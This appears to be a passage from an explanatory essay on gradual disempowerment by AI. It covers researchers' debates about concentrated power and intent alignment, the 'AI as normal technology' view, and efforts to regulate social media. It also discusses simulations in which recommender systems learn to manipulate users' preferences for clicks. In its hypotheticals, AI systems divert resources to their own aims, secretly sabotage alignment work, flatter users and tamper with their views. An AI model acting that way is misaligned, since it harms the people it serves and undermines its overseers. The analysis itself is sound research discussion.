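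His co-author David Duvenaud offered a historical comparison in a January 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs. Yet they mostly missed the new wealth and, as far as Duvenaud understands, ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. He also noted that, at the time of the interview, ordinary people could not directly buy shares in leading AI companies such as Anthropic, although bigger investors could.

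Both examples show that people at the top, or people with savings, can miss out on a boom. But the factory owners who overtook the aristocrats were human, and so are the private investors in AI companies. The examples are therefore evidence that power can shift between groups of people, which is the concentrated-power half of Davidson's dilemma. Duvenaud's conclusion that everyone could be disempowered also requires AI systems to end up directing the wealth themselves. He thinks this could happen if AI gained legal rights, and that it would be unstable to deny those rights forever to the most productive beings in society, though he calls this part of the story fuzzy.

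### Who would shape culture

AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but Davidson thinks people would still choose what to consume as long as they had money. Some would fall for content that exploits their weaknesses, as he believes already happens on TikTok. He expects those people to visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy the people who are flourishing.

Kulveit objects that this assumes tastes exist before the market does. Culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of it shapes demand. His example is anonymous social media accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money, that influence American political debate and even some of its richest participants.

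One participant in the discussion suggested that AI might not win this contest, because if AI makes engaging material cheap to produce, people who favour human control could fund some too. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, despite his hostility to its privileges, because no royalist was as witty. With AI, material favouring human control might be as entertaining as the rest even if it made up only 1 per cent of the output, and readers could choose it if they found its message more appealing.

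This is a better answer to propaganda than to habits people regret. Someone who already prefers human control can find material that supports it, but having good alternatives does not stop people from watching things they wish they hadn't. Davidson's mechanism, in which people copy those who flourish, also takes time and assumes that people can recognise why others flourish.

### Whether leaders could lose control

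Davidson finds it hardest to see how the people at the top could be disempowered. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. If alignment is solved, those people can have truthful superintelligent advisers, who would warn a president if the current course led to the president losing power. The leaders would also deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement could expect the others to retaliate, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

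He also doesn't think that letting AI make decisions always means losing control. People are often selfish and incompetent, he argues, and an aligned AI might get them more of what they want. He compares keeping every important decision in human hands to letting a ten-year-old make them.

Kulveit thinks this misdescribes how power works. In his view, a chief executive or prime minister is often closer to a servant of the institution than its master, and is rewarded with money and status. He argues that if the US government's AI serves the state in general, officials may end up approving decisions they don't really make. If it serves the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which he expects both citizens and the rest of the state to resist.

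His favourite comparison is with kings, who kept their titles while gradually losing their power. Another participant pointed out that this process was hardly quiet. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, partly because they had seen what happened to kings who refused. On this account, the history looks more like a violent AI takeover in some countries followed by surrender in others.

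The history supports Kulveit's narrower point that holding an office does not guarantee control. It supports his conclusion less well, since Parliament took the power that the kings lost. Davidson asked him why an AI that serves the state would ignore the state's official purpose of protecting its people, and why officials wouldn't notice and change its goals. To support his conclusion, Kulveit needs an example of an institution that no longer answers to any human inside it, but he has mostly described pressures in that direction.

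### Would intent alignment be enough?

In the discussion of the original paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the problem would arise at all if developers could align each AI with its designers' intentions without giving up much money, time or performance (a low "alignment tax"). He hadn't read the paper in detail when he first wrote this, but he gave his reasons more fully in later exchanges.

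He begins with the influence people already have. Someone who owns 1 per cent of the world's wealth could have an AI adviser as good as anyone else's and copy whatever investments were working for others, so their share should stay at about 1 per cent. Owners wouldn't have to coordinate for this to work, only act in their own interest. Shareholders would ask their advisers whether a new way of running the company would leave them powerless, and vote against it if so.

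Greenblatt does worry about human power grabs, but his argument doesn't apply to someone whose share is close to zero. It counters the claim that everyone will be disempowered, but doesn't address concentrated power, the other half of Davidson's dilemma.

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, listed three conditions under which he expected people to stay in control:

- AI is aligned well enough that its makers can prevent serious lying and tampering with measurements.
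- Nobody gives highly productive AI systems strong property rights before people can trust them.
- States avoid a world war of the kind that could destroy humanity or consume all its resources.

Roger was not certain that any of the three conditions would hold. He thought that if one failed, the feedback loops described in the paper would make it hard to restore. But he also thought the failure would be obviously catastrophic in its own right, so researchers might do better to work on the conditions directly.

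Zvi Mowshowitz takes the opposite view in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, his review of the paper. He calls solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse "Phase 1", and keeping control of a world full of more capable machines "Phase 2". Even if the AI in Phase 2 obeys every instruction, competition would still reward owners who stop supervising their systems, so he thinks owning an AI will often not mean controlling it.

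A defender of the paper made the same point with a simple model. Two teams of humans and AI compete each week, and the more powerful team survives. Team A tells its AI to gain as much power as it can. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that the humans must stay in charge. Team A wins, and its humans are no longer in charge. Even if B's condition slowed its growth by only 1 per cent a week relative to A's, A would be about two thirds larger than B after a year.

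But an owner can stay in charge without approving every step. Davidson says he could compete by letting his AI make as much money as possible without checking in with him, then spending the proceeds later. If the AI is aligned, Team B's condition puts it at almost no disadvantage. The model works only if staying in charge is a large disadvantage, which could happen because aligned systems perform worse or because proving that a system is aligned takes a long time. The same defender expects proof to remain very demanding even after alignment is technically solved, and thinks people who skip it will win.

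Much of the argument therefore depends on Greenblatt's phrase "at little extra cost". If the cost is high, competition may push companies to use less aligned systems even when better ones exist. Davidson would count that as a misalignment problem, and his opponents would call it a failure of competition. Both descriptions fit, but the remedies differ. A laboratory can try to lower the cost of alignment, while a government can require every company to pay it.

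#### Aligned with whom?

Kulveit also rejects the idea that every person will have a loyal AI. Companies and states build and operate most AI, so he expects it to serve them, and he thinks these institutions are much less aligned with people than they appear. One of the paper's authors imagines a government giving its AI a set of principles after a political struggle. Some officials want the AI to care about world peace and others want it to put the country first, so the principles are a muddled mixture. Factions keep editing them until the AI mostly serves the growth of one power structure.

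People might still have personal AI assistants, but limited ones. A company has good reason to stop its assistant from helping someone build a bomb. Duvenaud asked in the interview whether a government would allow assistants to organise a really effective protest against it. He fears that officials will have AI that does whatever they say while everyone else has "hobbled civilian versions". Kulveit imagines asking such an assistant about gradual disempowerment. It agrees that the government needs massive reform, says it can't help with that, and offers mental health advice.

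One possible partial remedy, proposed in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025), is to require AI developers to give outside companies deep access to their models. These companies could then compete to align the models with particular users, without the security risks of publishing the models for anyone to download. This would help only if the state agreed to it, and a state that fears organised citizens has a reason to refuse.

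### When people ignore good advice

Davidson and Greenblatt both rely on AI to notice dangers that people miss. Kulveit distrusts this step and has compared such answers to a shell game, in which the difficulty keeps moving to wherever nobody is looking. If future AI is to work out how society should stay in control, someone still has to decide what that AI is for and whether to follow its advice.

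The researcher Steven Byrnes argues that if people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences will not create any, a principle he calls the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him that price controls would hurt Venezuela, but he either did not ask or did not listen. Byrnes sees no reason to expect a different result if the economists had been AIs. Similarly, religious fundamentalists would avoid an AI if they heard it was changing people's beliefs, and many people would choose an AI that flattered them.

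Byrnes also considers the American officials who restricted COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. It is hard to imagine one of them asking an AI whether to make testing illegal, because the answer would be obvious. A junior official would be more likely to ask for the standard procedure, and a senior one for the decision least likely to cause embarrassment. An AI could answer both questions perfectly while the restrictions stayed in place.

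A developer could build an AI that gave more weight to the preferences people would endorse after reflection. Byrnes thinks this might work, but the wisdom would come from the developer. The AI would be changing what its users want, which conflicts with the idea that they stay in control. People who are not yet wise would also still choose whether to use it.

Byrnes presents this as one side of an argument with himself and does not reach a verdict. In most of his examples, the person who ignored the advice did not suffer most of the harm. Davidson's leaders would have more reason to heed warnings, because the warnings would be about their own loss of power. The law is therefore more worrying for people whose leaders choose badly than for the leaders themselves, which again points towards power concentration.

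### A newspaper nobody wanted to lose

Davidson's categories don't fit the following case. Suppose all 10,000 residents of the imagined city pay £5 a month for the local newspaper, which needs 8,000 subscribers to survive. Having a paper that watches the council is worth £8 a month to each resident, whether or not they pay for it. Then an AI assistant offers to summarise the paper's articles for free. One by one, the residents ask it to cancel their subscriptions, and it does what they ask.

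| What happens | A resident pays | Value of the paper to that resident | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone subscribes | £5 | £8 | £3 |
| Only this resident cancels | £0 | £8 | £8 |
| Everyone cancels | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Each resident gains £5 by cancelling as long as enough others keep paying. Once everyone has cancelled, the paper closes and they are all £3 a month worse off. Duvenaud gives a real example with the same structure. People who make clickbait know it isn't very good for viewers, and many viewers regret watching it, but a creator who makes something better gets fewer views. Giving each creator an aligned AI would not change what the market rewards.

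The newspaper's closure is a failure of coordination. The assistant followed every instruction, so intent alignment in the ordinary sense did not fail, and no resident gained power over the others. Davidson's dilemma is therefore not logically exhaustive, though he never said it was.

A few more details could change the verdict. A good assistant might know that its user wanted the paper to survive, and could suggest a pledge under which residents pay only if at least 8,000 sign up. If it knew this and kept quiet, it failed its user even though it fulfilled the request, and could reasonably be called misaligned. If its maker had forbidden it to organise users, it was aligned with the company instead of with them. If the residents heard about the pledge but didn't bother to sign, they chose badly or valued the paper less than they thought, and neither misalignment nor a coordination failure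 is a good name for what went wrong.

Much of the dispute is about how much "aligned" covers. Kulveit means an AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He concedes that the problem disappears if the word means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Under that definition, though, nearly any bad outcome would count as misalignment, and Davidson's dilemma would be no help in deciding what to build or regulate. Davidson's more substantial claim is that even if AI were aligned only in Kulveit's narrower sense, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

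The newspaper example also falls far short of disempowerment. The residents still have votes and incomes, and someone could start another newspaper. For everyone to lose control, failures like this would have to continue even when the stakes were enormous and the most powerful people had excellent advisers. In the comments on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors said he was unsure whether they would, and asked whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Better diplomats might end an arms race, or they might compete to make irreversible threats first. Nobody has evidence about such diplomats, so a ratio as precise as ten to one is difficult to defend.

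### Partly aligned AI

Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. That case depends on AI that falls somewhat short of what people want but never tries to seize power. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies across several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller businesses adapting their models. The most competitive systems spend some of their resources on aims of their own, and anyone who refuses to use them falls behind.

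People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. They say that an AI's wish to make paperclips is as good as anyone's, or that they don't care what happens in 20 years. Most prefer assistants that play down the danger. People who see the danger clearly tend to start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that divert more than 99 per cent of the value they produce to their own purposes.

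The people in charge might not stop this, because there would be hundreds of them and they would not expect to die. They would also have trouble making agreements, because one country's AI could check that another's would keep a promise only by inspecting how it was trained, and the other country would refuse because it couldn't trust the inspector. Humans would survive, but they would no longer decide how most of the world's resources were used.

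Davidson constructed a second version in which alignment is solved. Companies know how to build truthful AI but don't offer it, because it makes them look bad and customers prefer flattery. The companies deceive themselves too, so nobody gets a warning. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Employees would want truthful systems for their own use, and systems that are truthful about things people can check may be truthful about other things too.

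His main objection to the first version is that AI may not stay partially aligned for long. During the years that gradual disempowerment would take, companies could have millions of AI systems working to improve alignment, thinking more than 100 times faster than people. If those systems were aligned enough to help, each generation would be better aligned than the one before. If they secretly sabotaged the work, they would be misaligned in the power-seeking way that classical AI safety researchers already worry about.

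Partial alignment could plausibly persist. Systems might be willing to help but bad at understanding what people would want after reflection, because nobody can easily score whether they have understood it. The faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic was on well-specified tasks, and this task is not well specified. Alignment might also become harder as systems become more capable, as Davidson acknowledges, and companies might spend little on it if customers are content. His objection is a good reason to doubt that partial alignment would last for decades, but a much weaker one if the damage takes only a few years.

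### How better alignment could concentrate power

Solving the misalignment side of Davidson's dilemma can make the concentrated-power side worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that AI powerful enough to dominate humanity would, if aligned, give the people controlling it more power than anyone has ever had, and that it is plausible no human can be trusted with that much. An aligned AI would carry out a dictator's orders, which a misaligned one might ignore.

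Not every concentration of power is a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone predicting permanent disempowerment must still explain how the influence becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. Wealthy owners in a country with working courts and elections are in a different position from a ruler with an automated army.

Soldiers and officials can refuse or delay an order, and that check disappears when loyal AI replaces them. *Extreme power concentration* therefore suggests replacing it by requiring several parties to authorise important actions, building AI that follows the law even when its operator objects, and using audits to reveal attempts to take control. Law-following AI would, by design, be less obedient to the person giving the orders.

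## The case that ordinary institutions can correct slow change

The arguments about gradual disempowerment and concentrated power both depend on the assumption that voters, courts, unions and regulators will watch a harmful change develop over years and fail to stop it. History gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Competition once led American steamboat operators, meatpackers and clothing factories to neglect safety, until regulation made neglect expensive.

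Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use these examples in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. If they are right, inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press matter far more than a rogue superintelligence. But they think these slower harms are unlikely to be existential. They therefore share many worries with people who put algorithmic reorganisation first, but they don't expect society to be helpless.

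### Why society changes more slowly than technology

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages between a laboratory and its effects on the world:

- **Invention** produces new methods, such as large language models.
- **Innovation** turns the methods into products.
- **Adoption** is the decision of a person or company to use a product.
- **Diffusion** is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws, habits and kinds of organisation.

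A breakthrough can speed up invention overnight, but the later stages still move only as fast as people can test products, retrain staff and rewrite rules. Electric power barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factories gained much from it only after their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

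The development and adoption of AI are slower still when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades of a similar cycle of practice and improvement, because a car can't learn by crashing thousands of times. In medicine, a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed to work well when the company tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

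Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

That figure is now old, and some effects may have come sooner than "decades" suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap between young workers in occupations exposed to AI and other young workers. It opened within four years of ChatGPT's release, though AI may not have caused it.

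Slow diffusion also does little to protect people from software that has already spread. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as scoring criminal defendants, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques. They take this as evidence that institutions adopt advanced AI cautiously. It is equally good evidence that institutions already use crude methods to decide important matters, as Robodebt did with its averaging formula.

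### Resilience instead of control

Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to nonproliferation, which uses licences, export controls or bans on publishing models to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and the cost is falling, so governments could enforce the limits only by increasingly drastic means. They add that limits would leave many products dependent on a few models, and a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, much as flaws in Windows let worms spread through computers worldwide in the 2000s.

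Their example of a better defence is email fraud. The same request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a criminal, so training a model to refuse such requests will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Spam filters and browser warnings work whoever wrote the message. Regulators took a similar approach after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. They introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

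Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be useful under almost any view of AI. They want governments to protect the press and labour markets, hire technical experts, shield whistleblowers and make companies report accidents. But they also favour competition and openly published models, and they admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government therefore can't adopt their whole programme without taking a position on how likely superintelligence is.

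They acknowledge one awkward case, social media, where market forces arguably failed to make companies serve the public and regulators were slow to act. People can usually tell whether a car was at fault in a crash, and its maker's reputation suffers at once, but nobody can easily tell how much a feed contributed to a teenager's depression. Governments have also had over a century to develop road safety standards. This exception is important here because recommender systems are central to algorithmic reorganisation.

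### What they now say about AI's capabilities

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest and that unreliability was a major barrier to useful agents. In a July talk to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that capabilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and said they took recursive self-improvement seriously.

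Their claim has also become narrower. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) said their account would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. In the 2026 talk, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, such as recursive self-improvement. He added that he was not very worried about this, because no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

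They still think that human and organisational change, more than capability, sets the pace. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Companies have released stronger models since then, so this result may not last. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed fits either view, because it concerns well-specified tasks.

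Kapoor and colleagues now place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want technology to fit existing professions and rules. If AI designed new drugs much faster than before, the first group would expect cures almost immediately, while the second would reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years but want to know how to make them faster.

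Slow procedures delay benefits, but they also give people time to notice harm. If governments reform these procedures to get the benefits sooner, they will lose some of the delay that makes correction plausible. The argument from slow diffusion therefore weakens as reform succeeds, even if the reform is careful.

### Jedlička's objection to a quiet slide

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives a different, sociological reason to expect resistance. Jedlička criticises the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues because every feedback loop in them makes the danger worse. Feedback can also counteract a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Jedlička argues that societies contain many such mechanisms and that scenarios without them portray people as onlookers.

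One mechanism is interpretation, because people's reaction to AI will depend on what they think it is doing. A sound bank can fail if its customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who blame AI for redundancies may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause.

Gradual change can provoke protest. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and demanded rules on its use. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals whose jobs AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than workers in earlier waves of automation.

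AI is also likely to spread at different speeds and with different results across countries, because their institutions differ. The European Union has a tradition of strong employment protection, China's government controls both companies and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary standards. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, describe a loss of human influence that is global and permanent.

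The last mechanism is psychological reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened. People may feel it towards software that monitors them or tells them what to do. But Jedlička also expects some people to become attached to AI companions and defend them. He imagines a society divided between "AI-loyalists", many of whom depend on the industry for a living, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it.

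#### The social singularity

A technological singularity is a supposed threshold after which AI advances beyond what people can predict. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect that threshold, whether or not it arrives. Suppose most voters believe that AI will take their jobs within five years. Unions strike, a new government closes data centres, and investors withdraw. Because people acted on the prediction, the technology may then never reach the point they feared.

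Jedlička expects conflict because the two sides would have opposite interests and because many people already speak of AI as either salvation or the end of the world. With stakes that high, compromise is difficult. The social singularity might stop AI development, but it might also lead to repression or war.

Jedlička is right that resistance deserves a larger place in these scenarios. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to defeat it. So Jedlička has to show that resistance would succeed, and his historical examples are mixed. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect. The machines stayed in use, and Parliament made breaking them punishable by death.

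He concedes much of this. A government that suppresses an uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades, and a slow loss of influence could continue for a long time before any revolt. He also warns of survivorship bias, since the societies that recovered from past dangers may have been lucky. His argument makes a smooth, uncontested loss of influence seem less likely, but the resulting conflict might not correct the problem.

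### Three attempts to correct social media

Social media is a good test of whether institutions can correct slow change. Its ranking software reaches billions of people, and researchers still dispute how much harm it does. A legislature, a jury and a regulator have each tried to change it.

#### Australia's age limit

Australia's parliament passed a law in November 2024 that requires social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent anyone under 16 from having an account. It took effect on 10 December 2025 and covers services including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

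Other countries moved in the same direction. Denmark's government announced plans in November 2025 for a minimum age of 15, Malaysia's government said it would bar under-16s, and France's National Assembly voted in January 2026 for a limit of 15.

The Australian figure shows that a government can make large companies act within weeks. It is a poor measure of how many children left social media, because one child may have several accounts and may open another. Whether those who left are better off depends on how much harm feeds cause. The law also does not require changes to the ranking software, so children who turn 16 can join the same feed that lawmakers considered unsuitable for them a year earlier.

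#### American lawsuits over addictive design

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's internal research on Instagram and teenagers. Many families then began to sue social media companies. A 1996 law protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, so the families' lawyers focused on design features such as endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, and notifications.

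The first such case to reach a jury in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman who said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Snapchat's owner and TikTok settled before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million. Both companies said they would appeal.

Meta takes in more than the damages every half hour, and the verdict did not order either company to redesign its product. But the lawsuit was a test case for thousands of similar claims, and if many succeed, the total damages could make the features unprofitable. A jury's finding about one person doesn't establish how feeds affect teenagers in general.

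#### The European Union's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. It requires them to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and to offer a feed that doesn't rely on a profile of the user. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

Its quickest success involved TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. The app launched in France and Spain in April 2024. The Commission opened a case on 22 April, and TikTok suspended the rewards within days. In August, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

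The case against TikTok's main app has taken much longer. The Commission opened it in February 2024 and reached only a preliminary finding on addictive design two years later. It objected to endless scrolling, automatic play, notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. TikTok rejected the finding. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, charging X €120 million for misleading verification badges, poor records of advertising and obstacles to researchers, all of which are easier to prove than addiction.

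#### How long correction took

| Correction | Starting point | Date of action | Delay | Result at that stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian age limit | Instagram's launch in 2010 | December 2025 | 15 years | Platforms removed or restricted millions of accounts |
| Los Angeles verdict | The plaintiff's first use of Instagram | March 2026 | About 11 years | Damages, but no order to redesign |
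| EU case on TikTok Lite | Launch in France and Spain in April 2024 | August 2024 | 4 months | TikTok withdrew the rewards |
| EU case on TikTok's main app | TikTok's expansion in Europe in 2018 | February 2026 | More than 7 years | Preliminary finding only |

The starting points are rough, because nobody knows when a feed began to do harm. But comparing the two TikTok cases is still informative, because the regulator, law and company were the same. The regulator succeeded quickly when the feature was new and easy to remove. Endless scrolling and personal recommendations are the core of the main app, so TikTok has far more to lose by giving them up.

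These cases are good evidence that societies don't simply accept whatever algorithms do to them. They are weaker evidence that correction comes in time, because an institution can fix a system for future users without repairing the harm already done. A child who joined Instagram in 2012 was an adult before Australia's law took effect. The Dutch fine against Uber came six years after the first complaint, and many Robodebt victims waited even longer for full compensation.

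### Whether correction depends on people being needed

After almost five months of the Hollywood writers' strike, the studios agreed to limits on how they could use AI, partly because they needed scripts. If AI could have written scripts that audiences liked as much, the studios could have waited indefinitely. Kulveit and colleagues could object in the same way to any optimism based on past corrections, because those all happened while institutions still needed people.

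The social media cases depend less directly on labour. Australian children contribute little to the economy and can't vote, but parliament acted on their behalf because their parents vote. Governments also pay pensions to millions of people who have stopped working. Explicit control can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs.

But those governments still depend on everyone else's work and taxes, as Norway's does, so they don't show that voting would still constrain governments without that dependence. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people will still be needed, because supervising AI and deciding what it should do will become a large part of human work. If so, the conditions for correction will remain. But their essay excludes military AI, so it doesn't address what would happen if rulers stopped needing soldiers.

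### Why visible crises come first

Institutions also have to notice a problem before they can correct it, and politicians gain little from preventing harm that nobody has seen. In a study of American elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

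This bias is an even bigger problem for slow change driven by algorithms, because such change may never cause a sudden disaster like a flood. Journalists can report an AI agent's break-in at a company the next day, but they have no single event to report when a welfare agency gradually loses the staff who understand its decisions. Social media became a political priority after leaked documents and identifiable young victims made the problem visible.

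Gabe and Shimi (2026) are more pessimistic. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, they argue that society can no longer consistently absorb technological shocks, because people find destructive uses of a technology sooner than constructive ones, and laws and customs need time to catch up. They point to social media and industrially engineered junk food. These are real failures, but aviation became much safer over the same decades, so a few examples can't establish a general decline.

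Better information could reduce the bias. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make collecting evidence a policy goal in itself, for example by monitoring how people use AI and requiring companies to report failures. These measures would reveal some slow harms sooner. They would work less well for a shift in preferences, because people who are content with their new tastes would not see a problem to report.

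### When a change is too entrenched to reverse

A slow correction can still succeed if it arrives before the change becomes permanent. Jedlička describes how early choices become hard to undo once people have invested in them and built routines around them. One of his examples is Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which made one width of railway track the standard. The Great Western Railway had already built hundreds of miles of wider track and did not finish converting it until 1892, 46 years after the Act. Conversion was expensive, but the company still had engineers, money and another design to adopt.

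A change is too entrenched to reverse when the people who want to undo it no longer have the means to do so. Skills are one of those means. Suppose a welfare agency replaces 950 of its 1,000 caseworkers with AI. If each experienced caseworker can train four others a year, who can then train more, the remaining 50 become 250 after one year and 1,250 after two, so the agency can recover. If it has dismissed all 1,000 and the last of them has retired, it has nobody to train new caseworkers and must work out the job again from its records.

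The political means of correction can also disappear. Fossil fuels became entrenched before most people understood their effect on the climate, and many companies, workers and governments now have reason to resist giving them up. AI could become even harder to remove if the courts and regulators that judge it also depend on it. For example, a judge who needs a company's software to assess that company's automated decision can't independently check whether the decision was wrong.

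By these standards, most of the algorithmic reorganisation so far looks reversible. Australia ended Robodebt and repaid its victims, and platforms closed millions of accounts within weeks when a law required it. Reversal will be harder where nobody has maintained the older way of working. A government could test whether an agency can still work without its software by running it that way for a week, while it still employs people who remember how.

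## Whether recommender systems and superintelligence share one technical flaw

Most of the ranking software behind social media feeds is still in use despite age limits, lawsuits and fines. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this software has the same basic fault as a dangerous superintelligence. If he is right, the two problems partly share a cause, and research on one could help with the other.

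Engineers usually build AI by giving a machine a fixed objective and letting it find ways to achieve it. Russell argues that this approach will become untenable in the real world because objectives are so hard to specify completely and correctly. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* discusses both power-seeking machines and social media. He presents social media as perhaps the clearest example of technology shaping people when it should be the other way around.

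In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell explains that a feed rewarded for each click can show people what they already like, but it can also change them so that their clicks become easier to predict. He thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable, so a feed may get more clicks by making its users more extreme. The New Statesman quotes him as saying that feeds increased their reward "by making the user more predictable", although the software isn't particularly intelligent.

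Russell makes a theoretical claim, that a feed can gain by changing its users, and a factual one, that feeds already do this on a large scale. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. The theoretical claim is much easier to defend.

### How a feed can gain by changing someone

Suppose a feed in the imagined city can show a curious user either varied items or outrage. The user clicks on varied items 50 per cent of the time and on outrage 40 per cent of the time. Each outrage item has a 10 per cent chance of making the user permanently hooked, and a hooked user clicks on outrage 90 per cent of the time.

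The best choice depends on the feed's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later clicks count. With a factor of 0.9, a click on the next item counts for 0.9 of a click now, a click on the one after that for 0.81, and so on. Always showing varied items is then worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5 clicks, and a hooked user is worth 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9. If V is the value of always showing outrage to a curious user, then:

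V = 0.4 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × V)

The 0.4 is the chance that the user clicks the first item. After that item, the user is either hooked, which is worth 9 to the feed, or still curious, which is worth V again. Solving the equation gives a V of about 6.4, so the feed does better by hooking the user.

The feed does better with varied items only when the discount factor is below about 0.71, so a feed that gives little weight to future rewards does not steer the user.

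A factor of 0.71 amounts to looking only three or four items ahead, but that is enough only because the invented user is so easy to hook. If each outrage item had a 1 in 1,000 chance of hooking the user, the factor would have to exceed 0.996, which means looking about 250 items ahead. A feed's incentive to change people therefore depends on both how easily they change and how far ahead it looks.

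Hooking the user helps a feed that plans ahead get more clicks, much as acquiring resources would help Bostrom's machines achieve their goals, so it is not a side effect like the robot's broken vase. The feed can do this without any concept of a mind, as long as outrage tends to be followed by more clicks in its data.

### What happened to simulated users

Researchers have tested whether learning systems find this strategy without being told to look for it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a feed that recommends 30 articles to each user, each of them left-wing, centrist or right-wing. They assumed that articles from the opposing side make users more attached to their own side, which some experiments on social media users suggest can happen.

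The system learned a three-phase strategy. With a left-leaning user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what the user liked. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-leaning users and largely left the centrist alone, because polarising that user brought no gain.

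Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. Their definition, which does not refer to intentions, compares the trained system with one that the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect what users think. If the two would ever recommend different things, the real system is exploiting its influence.

A much simpler system earned similar total reward. It recommended articles at random for the first ten turns and then stayed with whichever source had received the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learning system kept learning the manipulative strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. But the result also suggests that a company might be able to give up such manipulation without losing much.

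The downside was greater in another simulation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared a short-sighted feed with one that planned ahead. They also trained a planning feed with a penalty for moving users away from their initial preferences and from the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

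| How the simulation scored the items users chose | Short-sighted feed | Planning feed | Planning feed with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
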